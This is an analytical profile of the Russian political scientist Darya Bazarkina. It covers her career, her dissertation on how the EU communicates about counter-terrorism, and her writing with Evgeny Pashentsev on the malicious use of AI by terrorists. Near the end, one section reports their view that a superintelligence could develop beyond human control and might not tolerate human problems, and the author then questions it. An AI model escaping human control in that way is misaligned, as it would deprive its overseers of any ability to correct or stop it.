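# Darya Bazarkina: career and work on terrorism, communication and the malicious use of AI

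## What is Darya Bazarkina's training and career?

Darya Yurievna Bazarkina is a Russian political scientist who studies how terrorist organisations communicate and how the European Union responds to them. Since 2019 she has also written about the use of artificial intelligence for psychological manipulation, often with the Russian historian Evgeny Pashentsev. In December 2024 she was a leading researcher at the Russian Academy of Sciences' Institute of Europe in Moscow. From 2017 she was also a professor at RANEPA, the presidential academy in Moscow that trains civil servants and managers. She came to this work through a research degree in history and roughly ten years of teaching public relations and journalism.

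### Two research degrees

Russian scholars can earn two research degrees, each with its own dissertation. The first, the Candidate of Sciences, corresponds roughly to a PhD. The second, the Doctor of Sciences, usually follows years of further publication, and many academics never take it. HSE University's *Marina Glaser*, a staff page about another Moscow scholar, places the Candidate at level 8 of the International Standard Classification of Education, alongside the PhD, and treats the Doctor of Sciences as a higher doctorate. According to the page, a Candidate's degree is enough to become an associate professor.

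Bazarkina became a Candidate of Historical Sciences in 2009 and a Doctor of Political Sciences in 2017. Both dates come from the author note in Bazarkina (2024), *Коммуникационное обеспечение антитеррористической деятельности Европейского союза в XXI веке*, a monograph that updates her 2017 dissertation. Neither that note nor the Institute of Europe's list of her posts and publications gives her first university degree or the title of her 2009 dissertation. In Russian sources, her "doctoral dissertation" means the 2017 work, although most other countries would call the 2009 degree a doctorate.

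### Posts since 2006

All the entries below come from the Institute of Europe's English-language profile of Bazarkina, except the last, which comes from the 2024 monograph. The profile is undated, and the newest publications it lists are from 2022.

- **2006–2008:** assistant (a junior teaching rank) in the history of world civilisations, Moscow City Teachers' Training University
- **2007–2012:** lecturer at the philosophy faculty of Lomonosov Moscow State University, first in public relations, then from 2008 in communication management
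- **2007–2013:** associate researcher at the Communication Management Centre of RANEPA's Russian-German management school
- **2008–2009:** associate professor of public relations, Griboedov Institute for International Law and Economics
- **2008–2015:** Sholokhov Moscow State Humanitarian University, in journalism; assistant at first, senior lecturer from November 2009, associate professor from September 2011
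- **2015–2018:** associate professor, Moscow State Pedagogical University, in journalism and media education and from February 2016 in communication management, advertising and public relations
- **2017–2018:** professor in the department of European integration processes, Institute of World Civilizations
- **2017–2020:** senior researcher, School of International Relations, St Petersburg State University
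- **From 2017:** professor of international security and foreign affairs, RANEPA
- **Start date unknown, in post in December 2024:** leading researcher, Institute of Europe

Many of these posts overlap. Around 2008–09 Bazarkina was working at Lomonosov, Griboedov, Sholokhov and the RANEPA centre at once, so the posts can hardly all have been full-time. Her ranks also don't form a sequence of promotions, because she was an associate professor at Griboedov in the same year that Sholokhov employed her as an assistant.

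Bazarkina's first post was in history. Every other teaching job she took before 2017 was in public relations, communication management or journalism, and she spent a decade teaching how organisations deal with their audiences. She moved into international relations posts only in 2017. This order suggests that she came to security from communication, although the titles of her later work might suggest the reverse.

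Bazarkina began three new posts that year, two of them professorships, and also received her second degree. This fits HSE's remark about how far an academic can advance with a Candidate's degree. But the Institute gives only years, so it is not certain that the degree came before the appointments.

According to the Institute, Bazarkina left Moscow City Teachers' Training University in 2008, but two of her 2012 publications give it as her affiliation. *Борьба с ультраправым терроризмом в странах Европейского Союза* (Bazarkina, 2012), a conference paper on far-right terrorism, lists the university's history faculty. *Борьба с ультралевым терроризмом в ЕС* (Bazarkina, 2012), a journal article on far-left terrorism, lists the same university.

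She may have kept a part-time post there or enrolled to prepare the second dissertation. The 2012 contents page of Moscow City Teachers' Training University's history journal, *Вестник Московского городского педагогического университета*, lists a piece by Bazarkina and three colleagues, "On the International Conferences: From Student to Doctoral Candidate". That would fit her having enrolled, but the title does not show which of the four was the doctoral candidate. Either way, the Institute's list is probably incomplete for the years between 2008 and 2012.

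### The doctorate of 2017

Most of the formal facts here come from the printed summary of Bazarkina's dissertation, which Russian doctoral candidates circulate before their defence. Bazarkina (2017) submitted the dissertation, *Роль коммуникационного обеспечения в антитеррористической деятельности Европейского Союза* ("The Role of Communication Provision in the Counter-Terrorist Activity of the European Union"), in the field of political problems of international relations and of global and regional development. She uses "communication provision" to mean the measures that support an organisation's work through communication, from management decisions to messages for the public. In the full dissertation, which has five chapters and runs to 380 pages before the bibliography, Bazarkina (2017) argues that weaknesses in the EU's communication helped the terrorist threat persist.

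She prepared the dissertation in the Institute of Europe's department of European integration research. Her consultant, the senior scholar who advises on a higher doctorate, was Olga Potemkina, the department's head. The defence was to take place before a dissertation council at the same institute. The day of the defence is left blank in the summary, so the year 2017 comes from the title page and the author's note in the later monograph.

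Outside scrutiny came from three official opponents, who review a dissertation and take part in its defence, and from a lead organisation, an institution that supplies a separate written review. St Petersburg State University was the lead organisation. The opponents were:

- Igor Bocharnikov, Doctor of Political Sciences, head of a non-profit research centre on problems of national security
- Igor Lobanov, Doctor of Political Sciences, senior lecturer at the Military Academy of the General Staff of the Russian Armed Forces
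- Alexander Pozdnyakov, Doctor of Philosophical Sciences, professor at the Golitsyno Border Institute of the FSB, Russia's Federal Security Service

The panel leaned strongly towards national security for a dissertation about the European Union, though this does not count against the work. None of the three opponents held a post in European studies, so that expertise had to come from Potemkina, the council and perhaps the reviewers in St Petersburg. The choice of opponents does fit the use Bazarkina had in mind, since she named the Defence Ministry and the FSB among the bodies that could draw on her material. She also cited Bocharnikov and Pozdnyakov in her literature review for their work on terrorism and geopolitics.

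Russian rules require a doctoral candidate to publish the main results in journals approved by the Higher Attestation Commission, the state body that oversees research degrees. Bazarkina reported 55 publications on the subject. Four were monographs, two of them co-authored, and 25 were articles in approved journals. Another 22 articles appeared elsewhere, six of them abroad, in Britain, Greece, Serbia and Finland. The other four publications were conference abstracts.

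That is a lot of work for 2010 to 2016, but it was concentrated in a few journals. Twelve of the 25 approved articles appeared in *Public Administration*, an electronic bulletin hosted by Lomonosov Moscow State University, where she wrote regularly for the section on communication management and strategic communication. Four more appeared in *Contemporary Europe*, starting in 2011, and another four in the history and politics series of one regional university's journal. Most of her readers at this stage were therefore Russian, and many of them read the same few periodicals.

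By 2017 Bazarkina had presented her research in eleven countries, from Portugal to Turkey. In April 2010 she took part in a seminar in Vienna on countering terrorism through communication, held with support from the anti-terrorism unit of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. The International Center for Social and Political Studies and Consulting, the Moscow association of researchers that Pashentsev directs, sent the speakers. In July 2013 she spoke at the European Conference on Information Warfare and Security in Jyväskylä, Finland, which published her paper on the EU's strategic communication against terrorism.

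Bazarkina also ran two seminars at Lomonosov's philosophy faculty on the media, conflict and peace. Participants included staff of the Venezuelan embassy. She joined the programme committee of a counter-terrorism conference in Rzeszów, Poland, in May 2016, and sat on the editorial board of the *Journal of Mediterranean and Balkan Intelligence*, published by a research institute in Athens.

### RANEPA and the Institute of Europe

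At RANEPA, Bazarkina began teaching subjects that matched her research. The Institute of Europe lists three courses there. "Russian Foreign Policy in Counteraction to the International Terrorism" is the first. "Russian Foreign Policy in the Field of Information and Psychological Security" covers protecting people and societies from harmful psychological influence, an idea that also underlies her writing about AI. The third is "Influence of Non-State Actors on the System of International Relations"; non-state actors include terrorist groups.

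She also continued some work with younger scholars outside the academy. After her research post in St Petersburg ended in 2020, she edited two 52-page collections from young researchers' seminars, which St Petersburg State University and the Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy hosted in 2021 and 2022.

It is harder to say when the Institute of Europe hired her, because its own profile of Bazarkina doesn't include the Institute in its list of her posts. Her dissertation shows that she was working with its department of European integration research by 2017, but a doctoral candidate can prepare a dissertation at an institute without being on its staff.

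The earliest evidence of the job is the web page for *Artificial Intelligence and New Threats to International Psychological Security* (Bazarkina and Pashentsev, March 2019), which lists her as a leading researcher in the Institute's department of European integration research and a professor at RANEPA. If those details date from the original publication, she held the post within about two years of her doctorate.

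March 2019 is a plausible but uncertain date by which she had joined. The Institute's profile lists her at St Petersburg State University until 2020, but the article's web page does not mention St Petersburg. She may have left that affiliation out, as authors with several employers often do, or the journal may have updated the author details later.

The firm date is much later, in December 2024. The Institute sent the 2024 monograph to print on the 10th of that month, and its author note gives the same post in the same department. By then Bazarkina counted more than a hundred publications, up from 55 in her doctoral summary, and her subjects had widened from terrorism to include hybrid threats and the malicious use of AI. The monograph was part of a research programme on European integration that the Institute had planned for 2024 to 2026, so the department probably continued related work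 after the book came out, though this does not prove that she stayed for all of it.

The evidence for her RANEPA post is older. The Institute's profile lists her as a professor at RANEPA from 2017 to the "present", but the page is undated and its latest publications are from 2022, so "present" can't be taken to mean 2026. The author's note of December 2024 doesn't mention RANEPA. She may have left by then, or the Institute may simply have been describing its own employee. The last firm date for her Institute post is December 2024, and her RANEPA professorship is reasonably well attested up to about 2022. Whether she still holds either post in 2026 is unclear.

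## What did Bazarkina find about terrorist communication and the EU's response?

In 2010 Bazarkina published a book on the activities and communication of the Red Army Faction, a far-left terrorist group in West Germany, from 1971 to 1992. The group no longer existed by then. The book may have grown out of her first research degree, which she had received in history a year earlier, since she left the book off the list of publications behind her doctorate. She then turned to groups that were still active and to the authorities trying to stop them. Her 2013 book covered communication in terrorism and counter-terrorism in the EU, and another in 2014 was about how counter-terrorist bodies might use communication management.

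Bazarkina changed her terms over time, writing of communication "accompaniment" in 2010, "management" in 2014 and "provision" in 2017. In the summary of her dissertation, she explains that she gave up "management" because nobody had yet fully worked out the techniques for managing audiences in this field. The change from "accompaniment" probably matters more, because that word suggests messages added to a policy already settled, whereas "provision", as she defines it, includes the decisions themselves.

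### Communication provision and strategic communication

Bazarkina's definition of communication provision covers an organisation's management decisions, its mechanisms for distributing information internally, and its messages to internal and public audiences. The aim is to have an intended effect on each audience. In the broad sense, schools, parties and the media all do this for counter-terrorism. Bazarkina studies the narrow sense, which is the work of national and EU authorities.

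She gives it four aims in counter-terrorism: to help audiences understand a message correctly, to make the message hard for terrorists to distort, to raise trust in the agencies, and to involve citizens in prevention. She distinguishes the term from "information provision", which mainly concerns the technical side, and from "propaganda", which traditionally means steering opinion through words and images.

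Bazarkina takes her definition of strategic communication from a 2012 book by Pashentsev. Under this definition, a state projects its strategic values, interests and goals into the public mind by synchronising its activity in every area of public life with professional communication. The state's words have to match its actions, and it has to consider how its chosen audiences at home and abroad will perceive both.

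Communication provision for counter-terrorism is strategic communication confined to a single policy. One example is the "exit programmes" that help young Europeans leave far-right groups. Some of these programmes also help them find work, which removes a motive for extremism and sends them a message about the state. Bazarkina thinks this help brings the programmes close to strategic communication, because real action backs up the message.

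### Three branches of terrorism

Europol, the EU's police agency, sorts terrorism into five categories in its annual reports: religiously inspired, separatist, left-wing, right-wing and single-issue. Bazarkina uses three, divided by ideology, because ideology determines what a group writes in its programmes and proclamations. She leaves out separatists because other groups became more prominent after 2001 and because parties close to the IRA and the Basque group ETA helped move both away from violence. She thinks separatist terrorism could return. The single-issue category mostly covers animal-rights groups, which specialists sometimes count as far-left because of their rhetoric.

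Bazarkina defines far-left terrorists as those who justify their actions with Marxist rhetoric. She separates them from left radicals, who also want revolution but think historical conditions must ripen first. Far-right terrorists explain their attacks with racial theory or aggressive chauvinism towards other peoples, cultures and religions. Quasi-religious terrorists justify theirs with religious rhetoric; al-Qaeda and Islamic State (ISIS) are the main cases.

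Bazarkina's definitions are partly political. She regards far-left ideas as distorted Marxism and quasi-religious ideas as distorted religion, but she regards fascism as an ideology of violence even in its undistorted form. She also reserves the word "revolution" for a move to a more progressive order, so she renames the political scientist Ehud Sprinzak's category of revolutionary right-wing terrorism as terrorism aimed at a coup. A reader who defines revolution differently has no reason to adopt her term. The far-left definition has a more practical problem, because many of her recent cases are anarchists, who are often not Marxists.

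Bazarkina objects to the terms "jihadist", "Islamist" and "Islamic" terrorism because the groups they describe use religious language mainly for political ends. Religious labels give people grounds for accepting these groups as religious, which she considers one of the EU's main communication mistakes. The labels also offend religious organisations that condemn terrorism and could be allies against it.

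The second argument is better because evidence could show whether a label helps recruiters, while the first overlooks that a group can have political aims and sincere religious beliefs at once. Bazarkina acknowledges that most European and American researchers write "jihadist" or "Islamist". The Russian scholar Ekaterina Stepanova had written of "quasi-religious" groups before her. Another Russian analyst, O. M. Nechiporenko, treats such groups as an offshoot of the far right. Bazarkina separates them from the far right because they are larger, have a different structure and can appeal to followers of a world religion from any nation.

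### How the groups communicate

Far-left communication has changed least. Bazarkina finds that its strategies are much the same as in the late twentieth century and only the channels are new. The intended audience has shifted somewhat, from the working class to students and intellectuals in protest movements.

The internet also solved an old organisational problem by letting militant groups communicate without direct contact. Michael Baumann, a former West German militant, blamed the Red Army Faction's defeat on its structure, because members knew the leaders and police could reconstruct the network from documents found on those they arrested. Italy's Informal Anarchist Federation avoids this weakness by having no standing contact between its groups, which communicate through their attacks and through anonymous texts online.

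Her most detailed far-right case is the National Socialist Underground, a German neo-Nazi group that murdered immigrants. It issued no programme and claimed to put deeds before words. In the ruins of a house in Zwickau, police found four discs with a 15-minute film in which a cartoon panther tours the places where the victims died. Bazarkina notes that the film closely copies the jokes, comics and borrowed pop culture of German protest movements. It may have been meant for newsrooms and Islamic cultural centres, and sending it to them would have turned a secret series of murders into a propaganda campaign.

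Al-Qaeda presented itself as a secret fighting organisation, whereas ISIS presented itself as a state with a single faith. Given this difference, Bazarkina credits ISIS with elements of strategic communication, because its expansionist rhetoric matched its actions.

Her newest case is *Kybernetiq*, a German-language magazine published three times between 2015 and 2017. It taught supporters of terrorist groups to encrypt messages and hide their digital traces. Each issue ended with an instalment of a science-fiction novel set in a future Middle East, where heroic fighters face an Iran ruled by artificial intelligence. Bazarkina interprets the novel as an attempt to recruit people whom ordinary propaganda would not reach, such as computer science students and cyberpunk fans. She suspects that it was written largely for native residents of German-speaking Europe, whereas al-Qaeda's propaganda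 of the 2000s had mostly addressed migrants. This is a plausible account of why the novel was written, but she gives no evidence that it recruited anyone.

### The case against the EU

The dissertation covers the period from September 2001 to the first half of 2016. Bazarkina hypothesises that the EU developed, coordinated and applied its communication strategy badly, and that this was one important reason the "war on terror" failed to minimise the threat. She argues that the same faults polarised public opinion and so gave all three branches new chances to recruit. She adds that communication depends at least as much on the structure of the agencies, their strategy documents and wider political and social conditions as on skill in public relations.

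Officials and journalists use words that tie terrorism to Islam or to left-wing demands. Terrorists then present counter-terrorism as a war on a faith or a political movement, which helps them recruit. Their attacks frighten the public, this fear strengthens the far right, and far-right hostility helps terrorists recruit further.

Bazarkina compared documents from EU bodies with those of national agencies, mainly in Germany, Britain, France and Italy. She read terrorist manifestos, press coverage and the publications of parties and religious organisations, and consulted specialists from eleven countries. She also studied how governments communicated after the attacks in Madrid in 2004, London in 2005 and Paris in January 2015.

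She praises much of the EU's response. The EU bodies have few operational powers but wide scope to communicate. Together they gather and analyse information, share it with governments and explain their work to the public. Europol's annual reports serve other agencies as well as its own staff. Eurojust, which coordinates prosecutors and judges, compiles databases of counter-terrorism law and sends information to Europol for those reports. In 2007 the two agencies opened a secure line for exchanging data.

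The EU created the post of Counter-Terrorism Coordinator after the Madrid bombings. Its first holder, the Dutch politician Gijs de Vries, could make recommendations but not propose laws or chair ministers' meetings. Bazarkina quotes a 2005 study by Daniel Keohane in which de Vries found that only ten of 25 governments took the role seriously. Some objected when he spoke on their behalf. His successor, Gilles de Kerchove, came from inside the EU's administration and gained wider duties, including monitoring the EU's counter-terrorism strategy. Bazarkina values the post's expert standing, but she thinks de Kerchove put too much weight on removing content and reintegrating people already involved, and too little on what had drawn them in.

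She traces the weaknesses to several sources:

- **Dependence on governments.** National services choose which intelligence to pass on, and they don't fully trust each other.
- **Poor coordination.** Several bodies collect similar intelligence, which she sees as useful, but their public statements sometimes conflict.
- **Political opportunism.** Her main example is the Spanish government's communication after the Madrid bombings. By contrast, she praises the French authorities for not guessing at the culprits after the attack on *Charlie Hebdo*.
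- **Cold War habits.** German security publications list legal left-wing parties, including the German Communist Party, as extremist.
- **Loaded wording.** The EU's 2005 strategy called for an unemotional vocabulary for discussing terrorism, yet official documents went on calling for a fight against "jihadism", "Islamism" and "Marxist-Leninist organisations".

She also complains that the EU's strategic communication teams had other priorities. One, under the EU's foreign policy chief, dealt with Russian disinformation about Ukraine, and another, under the Commission, dealt with Syria. This supports her point about scattered responsibilities. But she also claims that this choice of opponents in effect equates Russia with al-Qaeda and ISIS, which doesn't follow from giving two problems to two teams. Her own wording on Russia isn't neutral. In 2024 she used Moscow's official term, "special military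 operation", for its war in Ukraine.

### Do the attack figures support her?

In the 2024 monograph, Bazarkina says that the last noticeable rise in terrorist attacks came with the start of the economic downturn. She supports this with Europol's counts, shown here with a column totaling the three branches.

| Year | Far-left | Far-right | Quasi-religious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 55 | 1 | 1 | 57 |
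| 2007 | 21 | 1 | 4 | 26 |
| 2008 | 28 | 0 | 1 | 29 |
| 2009 | 40 | 4 | 1 | 45 |
| 2010 | 45 | 0 | 3 | 48 |
| 2011 | 37 | 1 | 0 | 38 |
| 2012 | 18 | 2 | 6 | 26 |
| 2013 | 24 | 4 | 2 | 30 |
| 2014 | 13 | 0 | 2 | 15 |
| 2015 | 13 | 9 | 17 | 39 |
| 2016 | 27 | 1 | 13 | 41 |
| 2017 | 24 | 5 | 33 | 62 |
| 2018 | 19 | 1 | 7 | 27 |
| 2019 | 26 | 6 | 7 | 39 |
| 2020 | 25 | 4 | 13 | 42 |
| 2021 | 1 | 3 | 11 | 15 |
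| 2022 | 18 | 4 | 6 | 28 |

If she means the crisis of 2008, the claim is partly right. Far-left attacks more than doubled between 2007 and 2010. But they had been higher in 2006, before the crisis, and by 2012 they had fallen to 18 although the eurozone was still in trouble. The number of attacks in the other two branches barely changed. This was also not the last noticeable rise, because the total quadrupled between 2014 and 2017, mostly through quasi-religious attacks. If she means the downturn of 2020, the claim is weaker, since the total fell from 42 to 15 the following year.

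Only the far-left figures fit the claim, and Bazarkina herself considers them inflated. In her dissertation, she objects that Europol's statistics include even hooliganism under left-wing slogans, which makes the far-left threat look many times larger than that from groups like al-Qaeda. That objection makes it hard for her to rely on these figures here.

She also links the fall in far-left attacks, from 25 in 2020 to one in 2021, with the anarchists' lack of organisation. But they were just as loosely organised in 2020, so something else must explain the fall.

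The table is even less useful for testing the larger hypothesis. It starts in 2006, so it has no baseline from before 2001 and misses the Madrid and London bombings. It also leaves out separatist attacks and doesn't record deaths. Quasi-religious attacks stayed between zero and six a year until 2014. If bad communication had been helping terrorists recruit since 2001, one might expect an earlier rise. Bazarkina herself connects the 2015 peak with the wars in the Middle East.

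### Did communication cause the outcome?

Her documents show fairly well that agencies used the wording she criticises and that terrorist propaganda presented counter-terrorism as a war on religion. They don't show that the wording affected readers. For that, she would need evidence that people joined these groups, or came to sympathise with them, because of how officials talked.

Case studies come closer to showing cause and effect because they follow events in order. The Madrid case can show how a government loses public trust through what it says after an attack, but it doesn't show that this loss of trust leads people to become terrorists.

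Bazarkina praises Germany's security agencies for carefully separating Islam from terrorism in material for the general public, but she also reports that many Germans saw no place for Islam in their country and that people attacked migrant shelters. Careful official language evidently didn't prevent polarisation. It may have reduced it, but finding out would require comparing Germany with similar countries.

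In 2016 Europol replaced the term "religiously motivated" terrorism with "jihadist" terrorism, which Bazarkina considers a setback. Quasi-religious attacks then rose from 13 to 33 in 2017 and fell to seven in 2018, so the figures alone don't show whether she is right.

Her broad concepts make the hypothesis even harder to test. She lists unemployment, segregated neighbourhoods, poor schooling and European military involvement in the Middle East among the causes of terrorism. Strategic communication includes deeds as well as words, so each of these could count as a communication failure, which would make the hypothesis almost impossible to disprove. If the hypothesis concerns only messages and wording, she has to separate their effect from that of unemployment and war, which she can't do by comparing documents.

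Other scholars she cites emphasize other causes. Writing about the far right in 2021, the Russian researcher A. A. Smirnov pointed partly to a reaction against Islamist attacks, but he saw a deeper cause in migration, which many people came to see as a threat to the West's existence. On the Coordinator, Bazarkina draws on a 2013 article in which Mackenzie, Bures, Kaunert and Léonard attribute disputes over the post largely to disagreement about who should hold power over home affairs. Neither account rules out an effect of communication, but the causes they give could explain much of what happened without it.

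In the dissertation's conclusion, she proposes measuring trust in the authorities, fear of terrorism, attitudes to terrorist ideologies, public action against terrorism, and the number of attacks planned by people drawn in by propaganda. Tracking these before and after a change in official language would test her hypothesis much better than attack counts would. The hypothesis is reasonable and she has illustrated it well, but she has not yet shown it to be true.

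### What changed by 2024

Bazarkina is less critical in the monograph. She sets out to assess the role of communication and no longer opens with the hypothesis that its faults helped terrorism persist. In her conclusion, she credits the EU with better coordinated operations, and the only weaknesses she specifies are dependence on national governments, poor coordination and some agencies' failure to explain their work to the public. She still rejects the term "jihadist".

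She focuses more on terrorist material online. She doubts that removing it can be enough, because copies appear elsewhere almost at once. She argues that citizens and security staff need to become harder to manipulate. She also follows the EU Internet Forum, which the European Commission set up in 2015 to bring governments and technology companies together.

After a gunman livestreamed his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, the forum agreed on a crisis protocol for such material. Governments, Europol or a platform identify a crisis and alert each other. Europol then coordinates the response while police and companies share information, and afterwards everyone involved reviews what happened. Throughout, governments must give facts to the public, partly to stop disinformation from spreading.

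Bazarkina calls the protocol an important achievement. It answers her earlier complaint about coordination, at least for the hours and days after an attack. But in 2017 she also wanted communication to begin before a crisis and to accompany better schooling and jobs, which a procedure for containing videos does not address.

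## How did Bazarkina come to study artificial intelligence, and what threats does this work describe?

Bazarkina began publishing on artificial intelligence in 2019, at first treating it partly as a tool for the authorities. Her conference paper *Advanced technologies combating terrorism in the EU* (Bazarkina, 2019) explained how big data helps to track terrorist propaganda online and noted that many researchers were discussing AI that could produce security analysis. The subject was close to that of her doctorate, which was also about how European agencies handle information.

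The idea of studying AI as a means of psychological attack seems to have come from Pashentsev. In *Experts on the Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Pashentsev (2021) traces the first systematic treatment of the subject to a speech he gave at a Russian Foreign Ministry round table in November 2018. This is his own account, but the joint publications he lists all came later. His March 2019 article with Bazarkina uses terrorists as its main example of hostile users, which probably reflects her expertise.

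In another conference paper, *The Threat of Using Advanced Technologies by Terrorists* (2020), Bazarkina returned to propaganda and studied how terrorists exploit the image of technology, for example by presenting the terrorist as both a fanatic and a skilled hacker. Her main case was the magazine *Kybernetiq*, which was aimed at young technology enthusiasts. She thought recruiters might also approach computing professionals and a wider public interested in both politics and advanced technology. In her 2024 monograph on EU counter-terrorism, she adds that established professionals would probably be rare recruits, because they care about pay and terrorists use propaganda to recruit cheaply.

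*Kybernetiq* also connects fictional AI with the real technology. In its serialised novel, the heroes are urged to build a "counter-AI" against the machine that rules Iran, and the magazine linked to material on deepfakes, which are AI-made imitations of a person's face or voice. So the editors had noticed AI by 2017, although this doesn't show that they or their readers used it.

Bazarkina developed the theme in *Terrorism and Advanced Technologies in Psychological Warfare*, a 2020 book she edited with Pashentsev and Greg Simons, who was then at Uppsala University in Sweden. The contributors came from eleven countries. Her chapter is about the image of advanced technology in terrorist propaganda and how to counter it. One Russian database credits another chapter, *AI and Terrorist Threats*, to all three editors, but Pashentsev lists it as his alone.

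In the 2020 conference paper, she reasons that terrorists would adopt newer technologies once ordinary consumers could get them, because they had already adopted drones, encryption and tools for monitoring social media. This is a sensible expectation, but it leaves open which technologies they would find useful and how much difference these would make.

### Defining the threat

Much of this work is based on the 2019 article "Artificial Intelligence and New Threats to International Psychological Security". Bazarkina and Pashentsev start from national psychological security, which earlier Russian authors had defined as the protection of citizens, social groups and the whole population from negative psychological influences. They found no definition for the international level, so they defined international psychological security as the protection of international relations from negative information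 and psychological influences that arise from international development. These include deliberate attempts by states, supranational bodies or non-state groups to destabilise the international situation for competitive advantage.

This definition is difficult to apply because somebody has to decide which influences count as "negative". Later in 2019, in *Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Psychological Security*, Averkin, Bazarkina and colleagues (2019) listed the strategists of "colour revolutions" alongside terrorists and criminals as practitioners of psychological warfare. "Colour revolutions" is the usual Russian label for mass protests that brought down governments in countries such as Georgia and Ukraine. Someone who regards those protests as legitimate politics could accept the definition and still reject this use of it.

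Pashentsev's definition of malicious use of AI (MUAI) has the same problem. He defines it as an intentional antisocial action, explicit or implicit. "Intentional" clearly excludes accidents, but "antisocial" is less clear, since his examples of antisocial circles range from terrorists and neo-fascists to corrupt officials, businesses and the media.

Bazarkina and Pashentsev classify MUAI in five ways:

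| Criterion | Classes |
|---|---|
| Readiness | in use now; possible but not yet used; possible in future; unidentified |
| Territory | local; regional; global |
| Damage | insignificant; significant; major; catastrophic |
| Speed of spread | slow; fast; rapid |
| Form of spread | open; hidden |

The first criterion is the most useful, because it separates what people have done from what they might do. The others need thresholds, because two analysts could easily disagree about whether damage is "significant" or "major", or whether something spreads fast or rapidly. Bazarkina and Pashentsev also don't sort their list of threats into these classes, so a reader has to work out which threats were real in 2019.

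### The list of threats

Some of the threats are physical attacks with psychological consequences. Terrorists might take over AI-run infrastructure such as a city's transport system, or turn commercial drones and driverless vehicles into weapons. Autonomous systems could also let them attack from farther away. Bazarkina and Pashentsev take some of these threats from a 2018 report by Miles Brundage and colleagues on the malicious use of AI, and add that such attacks could cause panic and upset relations between states. Their most extreme example is a group remotely setting off nuclear devices in several countries. They don't explain how the group would get the devices, which would surely be harder than setting them off.

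Other threats involve fabrication. Deepfakes of political leaders could provoke financial panic or war, and if they became common, people might stop trusting genuine recordings. AI could also generate portraits of people who don't exist, and bots could repeat a message until it seemed important. To show the scale of the problem, Bazarkina and Pashentsev cite an estimate that bots produced over half of online traffic in 2016, but bot traffic includes harmless programs such as search-engine crawlers.

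The work describes "prognostic weapons", forecasting methods that let someone change the future in their own interests and against the target's. Its example is EMBERS, a programme that a US intelligence research agency launched in 2012 to forecast disease outbreaks, election results and civil unrest. It processed about five million messages a day and could predict the date and place of a protest. A related technique, sentiment analysis, detects opinions and emotions in text.

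The last threat is much more speculative. Bazarkina and Pashentsev, borrowing from two Russian authors, imagine "synthetic information products" that would first drive large numbers of people into depression and then prompt them to take particular actions. They offer no evidence that this would work.

In 2019 they expected deepfakes to become realistic enough to affect elections as early as 2020, and thought a reliable detector could be years away. Today anyone can produce convincing faces, voices and video with consumer software. Their list has no entry for AI that writes persuasive text, although a chatbot appears in one of the scenarios. Large language models, which can write such text, have since become a main concern of research on terrorists' use of AI.

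### Scenarios and recommendations

Two scenarios combine these tools. In one, terrorists use AI to study people's behaviour online, choose victims and deceive them. In the other, they exploit forecasts of unrest and spread fabricated messages about who was responsible for an attack. The greater danger in both cases is political, because citizens may lose confidence in their government, or leaders with no time to check the facts may blame another state and even use force. Rivalry between states, distrust of institutions and fear of losing jobs to robots would make such a crisis harder to contain.

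Bazarkina and Pashentsev make several modest recommendations: specialist research centres, international cooperation, and better public information in place of sensational news stories. Discussing the article with the press, Bazarkina also advised teaching people to be wary of remote contact with strangers, as reported in Tasnim's *AI Technology May Threaten Int'l Psychological Security*. Other recommendations are for governments to explain terrorists' political and economic goals to the public and to bring people of different religions together in joint social projects. These ideas continue her earlier argument that communication must be accompanied by real policy.

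Two of the technical measures raise privacy concerns. One is a certificate for public events, which anyone invited could check. It might expose a fake meeting, but it would also give whoever ran the system a register of genuine political meetings. The other is AI that detects when people depart from their usual routes in dangerous areas. Bazarkina and Pashentsev say that such monitoring should not be active when nothing threatens a person, but the system could only detect an unusual route if it had already recorded the usual ones.

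Bazarkina and Pashentsev also recommend that governments make wide use of the kind of forecasting that they call a weapon in hostile hands. They see a difference in purpose, since a government would use the forecasts to prevent unrest through social and economic improvements. But a government could also use them to stop a lawful protest. Bazarkina and Pashentsev recognize the danger and call it "completely unacceptable" to help corrupt elites manage public perception better, including elites behind a democratic façade, but they don't propose a way to prevent it.

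### General AI and superintelligence

In 2019 Bazarkina and Pashentsev described all existing AI as narrow, meaning good at a single task such as playing chess or forecasting sales. General AI would match human intelligence, and superintelligence would far exceed it. For timing, they relied on a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, published in 2018. On average, the respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans within 45 years and a 10% chance within nine. Respondents in Asia expected this to happen in 30 years, and those in North America in 74.

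The description of narrow AI no longer fits leading models. Each can now write software, prove theorems, converse and carry out long tasks as an agent, all with the same underlying system, whether or not one calls this general AI.

Bazarkina and Pashentsev call a transition from general AI to superintelligence "a real possibility". They write that general AI would have its roots in human civilisation but might not tolerate problems such as pollution and the threat of world war. Particular people would build it, perhaps in a laboratory under militaristic or antisocial control. Neither a selfish group nor humanity as a whole would be likely to control its very rapid development into superintelligence. Humans might in time join that development through implants and genetic engineering, or the result might be only a more powerful machine that acts on human command.

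The third point is the most important, and Bazarkina and Pashentsev support it by arguing that superintelligence would be too advanced to control. Even if that is true, people might be able to slow or stop its development while the systems were still weaker. Bazarkina and Pashentsev refer readers to a 2018 book for their fuller position, but they mostly assert the point in the article.

It also fits badly under the heading of MUAI threats, because harm done by a superintelligence that nobody controls is not somebody's malicious use of it. The fifth point, that the machine may obey orders, is an alternative to the third. The outcome would then depend on who gave the orders, which is much closer to the article's main subject.

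### Does the article confirm its hypothesis?

Bazarkina and Pashentsev's main hypothesis is that the malicious use of AI raises threats to international psychological security to a qualitatively new level, which requires an adequate assessment and reaction from society. They used scenario analysis, historical analogies, case studies and what they call system analysis, and write that their study confirms the hypothesis.

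I doubt that these methods could confirm it.

A scenario can show what might follow if terrorists had certain tools and used them well, but not that they have the tools or that the public would react as expected. Analogies with earlier attacks make that reaction more plausible. Neither the scenario nor the analogies establish a new level of threat, especially since Bazarkina and Pashentsev never say what would count as one.

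Their own discussion points to a more cautious conclusion. They accept that people perceive crises much as they did before, and that the public cares more about how many people an attack kills than about the technology behind it. They suggest that AI may make crises faster and larger. That could be very serious, but it is a difference of degree unless they can show a point at which speed and scale change the outcome.

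The 2019 article also had little factual basis. It said that terrorists had already used AI to attack physical targets, and gave drones as an example. Bazarkina is more careful in the 2024 monograph, where she describes Islamic State supporters trying to buy drones in Denmark and notes that the drones had no AI. The 2019 article is more useful as a list of possibilities to investigate than as a test of a hypothesis.

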